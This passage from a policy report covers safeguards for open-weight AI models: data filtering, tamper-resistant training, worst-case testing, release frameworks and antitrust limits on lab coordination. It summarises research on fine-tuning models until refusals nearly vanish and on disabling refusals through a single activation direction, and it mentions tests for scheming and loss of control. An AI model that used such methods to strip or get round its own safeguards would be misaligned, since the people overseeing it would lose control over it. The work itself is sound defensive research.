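But the 20-fold improvement is over a very small baseline. Plain filtering held for about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning and suppression for about 2.1 million, roughly 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, suppression no longer outperformed token filtering on medical exam questions. Their largest model is also less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b. Someone with more computing power needs to repeat the experiment before a developer relies on the result.

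Rathi and Radford (2026) introduced token filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It hides individual words or parts of words from the model and keeps the rest of the document, which preserves more of the useful text. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford also found that filtering removes more capability from larger models, consistent with the protein results.

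*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a designated part of the weights during training and then removes that part. In tests on a bilingual dataset and on Wikipedia's biology articles, this achieved a better trade-off than filtering between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. It was also less affected by mislabelled documents. However, training takes more computing power.

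A company that sells closed models and also releases open ones might accept that cost. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run could produce a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Google or OpenAI could then offer the complete model to vetted biologists without training a separate model for release.

### Testing a model in its worst modified form

Developers usually test whether the model they are about to release refuses harmful requests, but attackers will use a version they have changed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI produced such versions of gpt-oss before its release.

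They assumed a skilled attacker who had good training software and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. With some further training, they cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version, with a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

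The researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 for comparison, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model at that level can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. They also compared against the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. In further tests with SecureBio, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

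Extra training on 264 hacking contest problems made little difference, and the model still did no better than o3 on professional ones. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or abandoning promising ideas, and had little to do with security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

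The team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But it also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

The conclusion also goes out of date quickly because it compares one model with its rivals of mid-2025. A year later, GLM-5.3 was building working browser exploits. Each developer has to repeat the test for each strong release.

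Few developers have the resources to copy OpenAI's method in full, but a standard public test would help. *TamperBench* (2026) provides open-source software for this and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. It describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which every team picks its own attacks and measures. A common set of attacks and measures lets a developer compare its model with earlier ones, but it can't replace a team of specialists who spend weeks on one model.

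### The research agenda and what developers report

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five groups. Three of the groups cover training data, tamper-resistant training and tampering tests. On testing, they ask which attacks a developer must try and which are redundant, because nobody has the resources to try them all. They also ask how a hosting platform could check thousands of models, since Hugging Face already struggles to find uploads that break its rules.

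The fourth group concerns partial release. A developer could, for instance, keep some layers of the model on its own servers while users run the rest. The developer would then have to find out how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers, and users would get slower answers.

The last group covers ways to trace a model after release. Developers can hide marks in the weights, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can remove them. Researchers can also work out which models descend from which using only the weights, but doing so for all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Tracing would not stop misuse, but it could help a host find altered copies of a model with a known flaw.

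Casper and colleagues also checked what developers report. They selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released language models in 2025, and read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Safety-related selection of training data | 6 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
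| Tests of deliberately modified versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Methods for tracing the model | 0 |

Even the six offer less than they appear to. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 covered filtering in three sentences at most, and some of the others described data for later training stages, where filtering probably does less to protect against tampering. IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section on filtering. DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards.

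A developer may do more than it reports, and several of the ten publish separate filter models. But outsiders can't learn from unreported work. Casper and colleagues blame weak incentives, since a private company that invests in these safeguards takes on risky research for little reward.

The count stops in October 2025, and at least one developer on the list has since become more involved. Concordia AI and Z.ai (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that an open release needs a wider margin of safety than a closed one, so a developer should act on lower capability scores before release. The framework would be more convincing if the documentation for the next GLM model included tests of a deliberately modified version.

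### What labs and open developers can each supply

The two sides have different things to offer.

| Method | From frontier labs | From open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Knowledge of which subjects are dangerous, trained filters, computing | Models trained with and without the filter, reports of what it removed |
| Tamper-resistant training | Computing for tests on larger models, experience of real attacks | Weights, including versions saved during training, and independent replication |
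| Worst-case testing | Private test questions, training software, specialists | Access before release, and time to act on the results |

Computing power is the easiest of these for a lab to give. The Anthropic Fellows Program supported Rathi's work on token filtering, and by the estimate in the paper's acknowledgements, the project would have taken about ten times as long without the program's compute. Deep Ignorance relied on other donors. The cloud company CoreWeave gave processors to EleutherAI for developing the filters, and the attacks on the finished models ran on a public British supercomputer.

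In return, open developers let others check the results. O'Brien and colleagues published their models along with the code for filtering and testing, so anyone can try a new attack on the models or compare one trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. No closed lab has offered outsiders a matched pair of models like this.

Large developers should be able to afford filtering. The full Deep Ignorance filter took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,900 processor-hours. If processing time grows in proportion to the amount of text, filtering 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 processor-hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would cost a little over $300,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Filtering mistakes are more expensive, because a developer may notice them only at the end of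 a long training run and then have to start again.

Timing is harder to arrange, because a lab's warning about a dangerous subject has to reach an open developer before pretraining begins, probably many months before anyone outside the company knows a new model is coming. Worst-case testing can wait until the weights exist, so it is probably the easier place to begin working together.

The research is useful to any developer that reads it, whether or not others take part. But using it is a form of restraint, and a filter in one developer's model does little if an equally capable unfiltered model is available. Better methods make restraint easier but don't remove this problem.

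### What to publish and what to share privately

Researchers in this field already withhold some of their materials. Wallace and colleagues described their malicious training only in outline and did not release the resulting weights. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered text. Maiwald and colleagues went further and withheld the weights, the data and the code for fine-tuning, although they published enough detail for a specialist to repeat the work.

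Labs can safely publish most of what other developers need to judge a method, including how the filter works, how much text it removed, what capabilities the model lost, and how much fine-tuning the finished model withstood. They can publish failures too. O'Brien and colleagues reported that teaching a model false biology gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, which may save another team an expensive experiment. OpenAI's admission that its data reduction had no clear effect is useful for the same reason.

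The documents that a filter removes are the most sensitive part of the filtering work, because training a model on them would be a good way to undo the filter's effect. Deleting them, or storing them as carefully as unreleased weights, would be safer than sharing them.

Deciding whether to publish a list of dangerous topics takes more judgement. General terms such as "pathogen" reveal nothing sensitive. A detailed list compiled by a lab's biologists could show an attacker which methods experts worry about most, so the lab may have to share it privately. A trained filter carries a similar risk, since an attacker could run it over the public internet and keep whatever it rejects.

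Sharing a filter privately with an open developer is awkward when the developer is also a competitor, because the lab would reveal what it considers dangerous and the developer might have to reveal its training data. AISI, which already works with dangerous material and with open-model researchers, could act as an intermediary. It could hold filters from several labs, run them on a developer's data and return only the list of documents to leave out. The developer would still have to trust AISI with its data, and would learn something about the filter from the results. But no lab would have to give its filter to a rival, and AISI could refuse requests that looked like attempts to collect dangerous text.

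Outsiders would also want to know whether the developer had left those documents out. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could prove this without revealing the data, but they require far too much computing for large models. For now, AISI would have to test the finished model for the knowledge those documents contain, preferably with questions the developer has never seen.

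## Common rules for releasing weights

A developer that has filtered its training data and tested a modified version of its model still has to decide whether to publish the weights, and for now each developer uses its own standards. Özcan and colleagues give an example from mid-2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but the two companies had no common test to determine whether it was.

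### What a release rule contains

A release rule needs a threshold, a test, a decision and a set of steps. The threshold is the level of a dangerous ability above which the developer will not simply publish the weights, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The test shows whether the model has reached that level, and for open weights it has to include versions with the safeguards trained out. The decision is what to do about the result, and a good rule specifies who makes it and what happens when the result is unclear. The steps are forms of limited access that the developer can offer before or instead of full release.

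Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes such steps from a developer's side. The company, which released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, would first let a limited group use a new model over the internet, then open monitored access to everyone. It could also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers. Until the weights are public, the company can watch for misuse and cut off users' access. The company would widen access only when the evidence supports it, so a model might stop at any step.

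Thinking Machines admits that this is "not a complete release standard". It has not settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next step, what should stop it, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Those are the hardest parts of any release rule. Until a developer writes them down, outsiders can't tell whether it followed the rule or released the model when it suited the business.

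### From a warning to a practice

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some near-future models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They accepted that open release had done far more good than harm until then, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They expected this to change because publishing an AI model helps attackers in ways that publishing ordinary software does not, and because researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's flaws.

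Seger and colleagues recommended staged release, risk assessments that consider fine-tuning, and detailed standards for which parts of a model to publish and when. They wanted developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to write these standards together. They doubted that every developer would follow the standards voluntarily, so they also called for governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

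In July 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, published guidance that divided the work among more people. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* summarises the guidance as covering the original developer, those who adapt a model, hosting services and the makers of applications, because each can do something different. Extending release rules beyond the developer was useful. A host, for example, can ask who is downloading a model long after the developer has lost control of it.

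In August 2026, Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, applied staged release to GLM-5.3. It announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia later wrote a release framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a neutral observer.

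Z.ai had not expected to need the delay. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the company says that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A rule that requires tests only for new base models would not have required testing GLM-5.3.

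A rule also has to specify which versions of a model it covers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still on hold. Flash may well be too weak to matter, but a rule should require the developer to show this before releasing the weights.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It adapts an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab that often assumes the developer can monitor users and withdraw a model. The new version covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, which excludes nearly all models on Hugging Face. Its six stages are identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing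 the risk, and governance.

#### Identifying risks

The first stage lists the risks that open release makes worse. Some involve misuse. For example, the developer can't see what people do with the model or make them keep the marks that identify AI-generated text or images. Others involve accidents, such as a flaw in a popular model spreading to everything people build on it. Concordia and Z.ai think misuse of the largest models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning those models takes expensive hardware.

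They leave out loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. They say no substantial evidence shows that open release increases this risk more than closed release does, and promise to add the risk if such evidence appears.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can switch off a closed model that starts to behave dangerously, but nobody can switch off every copy of an open one. That difference matters even if open and closed models are equally likely to misbehave. The omission is also incomplete, since the framework takes its "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from the earlier framework, and these include loss of control. A model that crossed that line would presumably still have to stay private, but the framework gives developers no advice on how to test for it with open weights in mind. Other developers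 do test for loss of control. For example, Thinking Machines had Apollo Research check Inkling for scheming and sabotage before releasing it.

#### Setting thresholds

Concordia and Z.ai judge risk along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where the model runs and who oversees it | Anyone can run it anywhere, without the developer's limits |
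| Threat source (T) | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability (C) | The abilities that make the harm possible | What counts is the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can adapt the model too, and run it themselves |

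A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. This is an overall judgement, not a numerical sum, and the verdict on the same model could change from year to year as hospitals' cyber defences get better or worse.

Open weights need a wider margin of safety, so an open developer should set a lower maximum test score for release than a closed developer would. Suppose a closed and an open model get the same score on a test of hacking ability. The closed model is less dangerous than its score suggests, because its developer can use filters and account bans to stop some attackers. Someone may fine-tune the open model to hack better, with nobody monitoring them, so its score understates the danger. A professional team can also strip out the open model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no special skill to download.

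Concordia and Z.ai don't say how much lower. Two honest developers could apply the same four dimensions to the same model and reach opposite decisions, which is a serious weakness in a common rule. Resilience is especially hard to judge because a released model reaches every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

#### Analysing and evaluating the model

The developer should begin the analysis before training by estimating the "safety gap", the difference between what the model will do with and without its safeguards, because this gap tends to grow with the size of the model. Before release, the developer should attack its own model in the ways that users could, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with what is already available. The case of GLM-5.3 shows why the developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change in the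 data, the training method or the tools the model can use.

After release, the developer can see very little of how people use an open model, so Concordia and Z.ai suggest monitoring indirect signs. For example, abuse of comparable closed models may show what people are doing with the open ones. Only the companies that run closed models have that information, so this part of the framework would work much better if frontier labs shared it.

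The evaluation places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, even a maliciously modified version would be broadly acceptable, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining option is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

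#### Reducing the risk and governing the release

Most of the recommended safeguards come before release. The main one is data filtering, followed by tamper-resistant training and separate filter models. The framework also expands the role of hosts, which could check who downloads a risky model. But people who upload modified versions often drop the original terms of use, so a check on the original download page won't cover every copy.

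Concordia and Z.ai want everyone who adapts, hosts or deploys a model to have their own governance procedures, since the developer's committees have no power over them. They leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model and causes harm.

#### Whether Z.ai is bound by it

Z.ai has not bound itself to the framework. Three of its employees helped write it, but the text contains no promise that the company will apply it to the next GLM model, and no penalty or outside check if the company doesn't. The framework cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but doesn't give the threshold the model had to meet or the test results that allowed the release. Z.ai was willing to wait two weeks in that case, but it is not yet known whether it would withhold a model for longer or permanently.

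### Who should set the threshold

In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, but they give the main role to public bodies. AI safety institutes would work with outside specialists to define thresholds and tests. Most models could still be fully open. If a model above the threshold would be valuable to science, the developer could offer downloads only to verified researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting without getting the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer would keep the model private, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then never have access to it.

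| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | What the test covers | Steps short of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | The developer, using the four dimensions | Modified versions, compared with available models | Access for vetted partners, gated downloads, access over the internet |
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety institutes and specialists | Specific threats, such as the creation of a pathogen | Sandboxes, downloads for verified researchers |
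| Thinking Machines | The developer, case by case | Internal tests, outside testers, versions without refusals | Limited access, then monitored access, hosted fine-tuning |

Thresholds set by public bodies would be more credible, because a developer that sets its own has an interest in passing. They would probably also be slower, and the institutes don't all have the same priorities. Özcan and colleagues note, for example, that Singapore's institute focuses on particular applications and Britain's on frontier risks.

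Verified downloads also carry the risk that one careless or dishonest researcher among hundreds will put the weights online, where they would stay. Sandboxes avoid this risk, but researchers can do less in them.

### How Meta, OpenAI and Google treat their own open releases

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve company policies, including those of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their common elements include capability thresholds, measures to keep outsiders from getting the weights, and limits on deployment. A company that publishes the weights can no longer keep them from outsiders and loses much of its ability to limit deployment. A policy that requires strong protection of the weights above some threshold therefore rules out open release above that threshold, even if it doesn't mention open release.

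OpenAI has gone furthest in testing an open model against its own policy, with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. But OpenAI wrote the policy, ran most of the tests and decided to release the weights, and no outside body could have overruled it.

Meta was much less open about Llama 4, its main open release of 2025. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of the model against Meta's own framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Google avoids most of the problem by publishing only Gemma and keeping its more capable Gemini models closed. That is easy for a company that earns its money from a closed model, but Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their best models and would give up far more by doing the same.

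### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose ten developers can each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of following a common rule. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten follow it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So the rule will probably fail even though every developer is fairly reliable. For a 90% chance that all ten follow it, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

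These numbers are only an illustration, and the developers' decisions would not be independent. If the same pressures act on all of them, they will tend to keep or break the rule together, and the probability that all keep it rises above 0.35. The probability also depends heavily on the number of developers, and is 0.73 if only three can build a model at the dangerous level. A rule is therefore easier to keep when it covers only the most capable models.

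But 0.9 may be too high. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, including two important open-weight developers, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover safety in general and don't measure how a company would behave under a release rule, but they hardly suggest 90% reliability.

The second calculation is how much time the world gains when a developer withholds a model. If one developer withholds a model for twelve months and another publishes an equally capable one after four, the world gains four months before anyone can download a model that capable. For the remaining eight, the first developer loses users and income without delaying access any further.

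More competitors make the gain smaller. If three competitors each had the same small chance of releasing an equal model in any given month, and each would take twelve months on average, the first such model would appear after about four months on average.

Withholding a model is therefore most useful when its developer is well ahead. By this measure, there was little reason to withhold Kimi K3 for its general ability, since GLM-5.3 tied with it on the Artificial Analysis index within a month or two. In Z.ai's tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 had a clearer lead in exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 32.2% for Kimi K3. But a developer with a clear lead also gives up the most by waiting. Competitors could agree to wait together, but that may conflict with competition law.

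### Marginal risk and the evidence for it

Developers usually defend an open release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, but that risk depends on which existing models the release is compared with. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. If the comparison includes closed models, GLM-5.2 added almost no risk. But a criminal who uses GPT-5.2 has to get past OpenAI's safeguards and may lose the account, so for misuse the fairer comparison is with other open-weight models.

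Thinking Machines made that comparison for Inkling by training versions that complied with harmful requests. It found that they were no more helpful for weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release and found no meaningful increase in real-world risk. These results are good evidence about Inkling, but little can be inferred from them about the next frontier model because Inkling was not at the frontier.

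Supporters of open release can also point to Kimi K3. In July 2026, the American and British institutes tested it on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that the threat may be smaller than the alarm suggests.

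However, Kimi K3 is a poor guide to GLM-5.3. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so his warning alone would be weak evidence, but GLM-5.3's later results on Chrome and Firefox exploits support it. Anthropic, which ran the Chrome tests, also competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI, which listed the Firefox result, does not sell a competing model.

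There is less evidence of actual harm. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Axios doesn't say whether the agents ran on open-weight models, or whether the attack would have failed without them.

Bengio and colleagues' warning about small increases in risk applies even to honest comparisons. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, and everyone regards 5% as acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 63% higher, although every developer stayed within the accepted increase. A rule could prevent this by comparing every model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year. If the limit were 20% above the risk on that date, the fourth release would exceed it. The fourth developer would object that the first three models used up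 most of the allowance, and that withholding its own model won't remove theirs. The objection is fair, but the limit would have no effect if regulators accepted it every time.

The same logic can weaken other protections. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the EU's code of practice, exempts a company from protecting an unreleased model if a better open-weight model is already on the market. Guarding a model that is worse than a free download achieves little, but under this rule each strong open release lowers the security that other companies have to maintain.

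### What defenders can do with a delay

A delay of a few months is most useful when defenders already have the model. They can use it to find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers get the same tool. Thinking Machines compares this to the responsible disclosure of software flaws.

Z.ai combined its delay with this kind of help. By the day of the announcement, its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to the company's own ledger. Z.ai also offered to scan maintainers' code.

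Two weeks was still very short, since maintainers need about that long on average just to patch a serious flaw. A delay of three or four months would have been more useful, but only for projects, such as Firefox, that have people to do the repairs.

Open release helps defenders as well. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, of the AI risk group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both points favour a staged release over a permanent ban, because defenders need the model and the slower ones, such as hospitals, need it first.

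### Incumbents and open study

A company that sells a closed model benefits when its competitors can't publish theirs. If a common rule requires months of expensive testing, OpenAI and Google can afford the testing more easily than a small company can. Critics were already warning in 2023 that restrictions would leave control over AI with a few large labs, as Seger and colleagues acknowledge. Thinking Machines, a newer company, adds that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI could become concentrated in the same few labs.

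According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary cyber reviews cover certain closed frontier models but no open ones so far, so existing rules don't all favour closed models. But a rule written mainly by the large labs could easily favour them too much. The risk is smaller if the rule applies only near the frontier, as Concordia and Z.ai propose, and if a public institute pays for the tests. Closed developers should also have to publish their results, so that open developers aren't the only ones under scrutiny.

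Restrictions can hurt safety research too. Researchers found that they could switch off a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines points out that these findings required access to the weights. Closed developers learned from this work how shallow refusal training is.

Much of this research doesn't need the newest model, so a few months' wait would do it little harm. The wait would do more harm to research on abilities that only the newest models have. The developer can let vetted researchers study the weights earlier, as Thinking Machines suggests, but then the developer chooses who examines its own product. It would be better for an institute or a university consortium to choose, since a company may be reluctant to admit its harshest critics.

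### A rule that one developer can start alone

Some parts of a release rule are useful even if only one developer follows them. Publishing the threshold before testing lets outsiders check the release decision. Reporting how a maliciously modified version of the model performed gives the next developer results to compare with its own. Giving maintainers and hosts early access for a fixed time helps defenders.

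Z.ai could start by applying its own framework to its next GLM model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have already tested a Chinese open-weight model together, so they could run the same tests on the GLM model before Z.ai releases the weights. If Z.ai stated in advance which score would lead it to withhold the weights, outsiders could check whether it followed that rule.

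## Competition law and commercial interest

A developer that sets its own release rule runs little risk under American competition law, because the main prohibition, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to agreements. It bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Whether safety coordination is lawful therefore depends mostly on what the companies have agreed to do, and much less on their reasons.

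Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects most safety cooperation to fall under the rule of reason and probably to survive it. But a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. The Justice Department (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

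### What companies may agree on

| Act | Likely treatment | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a safety tool on its own | There is no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply | Very little |
| Companies exchange technical details of threats | Usually lawful | Prices, product plans or release dates slip into the exchange |
| Companies test models together | Rule of reason | Access to unreleased models reveals commercial plans |
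| Companies write a common standard | Rule of reason | The standard shuts out competitors |
| Companies agree to delay or withhold models | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement itself restricts output |

Companies that exchange threat data have the most official support. In 2014 the DOJ and FTC announced that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The next year Congress passed an explicit antitrust exemption for companies that exchange such information for cybersecurity purposes. Information about a jailbreak that produces attack code fits these provisions fairly well. A warning that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen fits them less well, because the danger isn't a cyberattack and the warning reveals the lab's progress. Felstead (2026) sees some merit in applying the existing exemption to AI safety research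 but would prefer Congress to mention AI expressly (*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

Leaving competitors out of an exchange can also cause legal trouble. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to consider whether their arrangements exclude anyone. If developers came to need threat reports to run a model safely, an open-weight competitor excluded by the large labs might have grounds for complaint. Competition law is therefore a poor excuse for excluding Hugging Face from the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, and could even be a reason to admit it.

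The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Companies can notify the DOJ and FTC of a joint project. Courts must then judge the covered research under the rule of reason, and the companies can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover labs that design attack tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. The same should hold for a lab and an open-weight group that jointly train matching models with and without a data filter.

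The European Union also favours some joint research. Its 2023 regulation on research agreements, which Felstead quotes, states that joint research should bring the most progress when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. A lab with private test questions and an open developer with weights fit that description well. The regulation also lists quicker launches of new products among the likely benefits to consumers, so its reasoning offers little support for companies that want to delay a launch together.

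### Agreements to wait

Felstead examines a scheme in which developers pause work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. A lab that decides for itself whether to pause faces little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, however, they risk falling under the per se rule, because they have agreed to limit what they develop and sell.

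In an intermediate version, every lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any lab's model fails the audit. Using an independent auditor with fixed tests would help the labs argue that the agreement should be judged under the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still stop another company's work. Only a legal requirement to pause removes the antitrust risk, because complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

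A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output. The NCRPA doesn't help either, because it excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their products. The companies' best hope may be that judges sometimes avoid the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience with.

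An agreement to withhold weights would face much the same risk. The developers could argue that downloads are free, so nobody pays more when a model stays private. But many companies sell access to open models and compete on price, and their customers could lose a cheap option.

Developers that each follow their own release rule avoid this risk, but they give up the assurance that competitors will wait too, which is the main reason to want an agreement.

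### Standards that open developers can't meet

A common standard can harm competition even if nobody agrees to delay anything. Suppose the largest labs wrote a standard that required every developer to monitor users and withdraw a dangerous model within a day. OpenAI could comply for its closed models, but no open-weight developer could, no matter how safe its model was. If cloud companies and large customers then bought only certified models, the standard would work much like a ban on open weights.

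An antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards using safety as a pretext. The labs could reduce this risk by specifying the result instead of the method. A standard might require that a model, even with its safeguards removed, not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. A closed developer would then have an advantage only where its control over users made the model safer. Open developers should also have votes on the standard, since comments are easy to ignore.

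### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote, which Holland & Knight quote, he mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions.

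Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different position, saying the company would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The following day, its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that OpenAI had been working for several weeks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework. According to the Greek technology publication Infocom, Lehane thought no exemption was necessary but gave no details of the framework.

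Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they may have meant different activities. If the framework covers tests, incident reports and safeguards, existing law probably allows it. If it also sets conditions under which a lab must stop training or hold back a model, the companies have the problem Amodei described. They could settle much of the question by publishing the framework, which would also show open-weight developers whether the three labs were writing rules that might later apply to them.

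Lawyers had warned that coordination between the largest labs might count as a restriction of output. On 18 September, four consumers made that claim in a California class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

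That is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. An executive can endorse a competitor's idea without promising to do anything, and courts have held that companies don't break section 1 merely by watching each other and behaving alike. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms joint work, but how useful depends on what that work covers.

The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts accept that reasoning, executives will have a reason to stop discussing legal problems in public. They would do better to ask the DOJ for its view of a specific plan and wait for the answer before starting.

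### The official response

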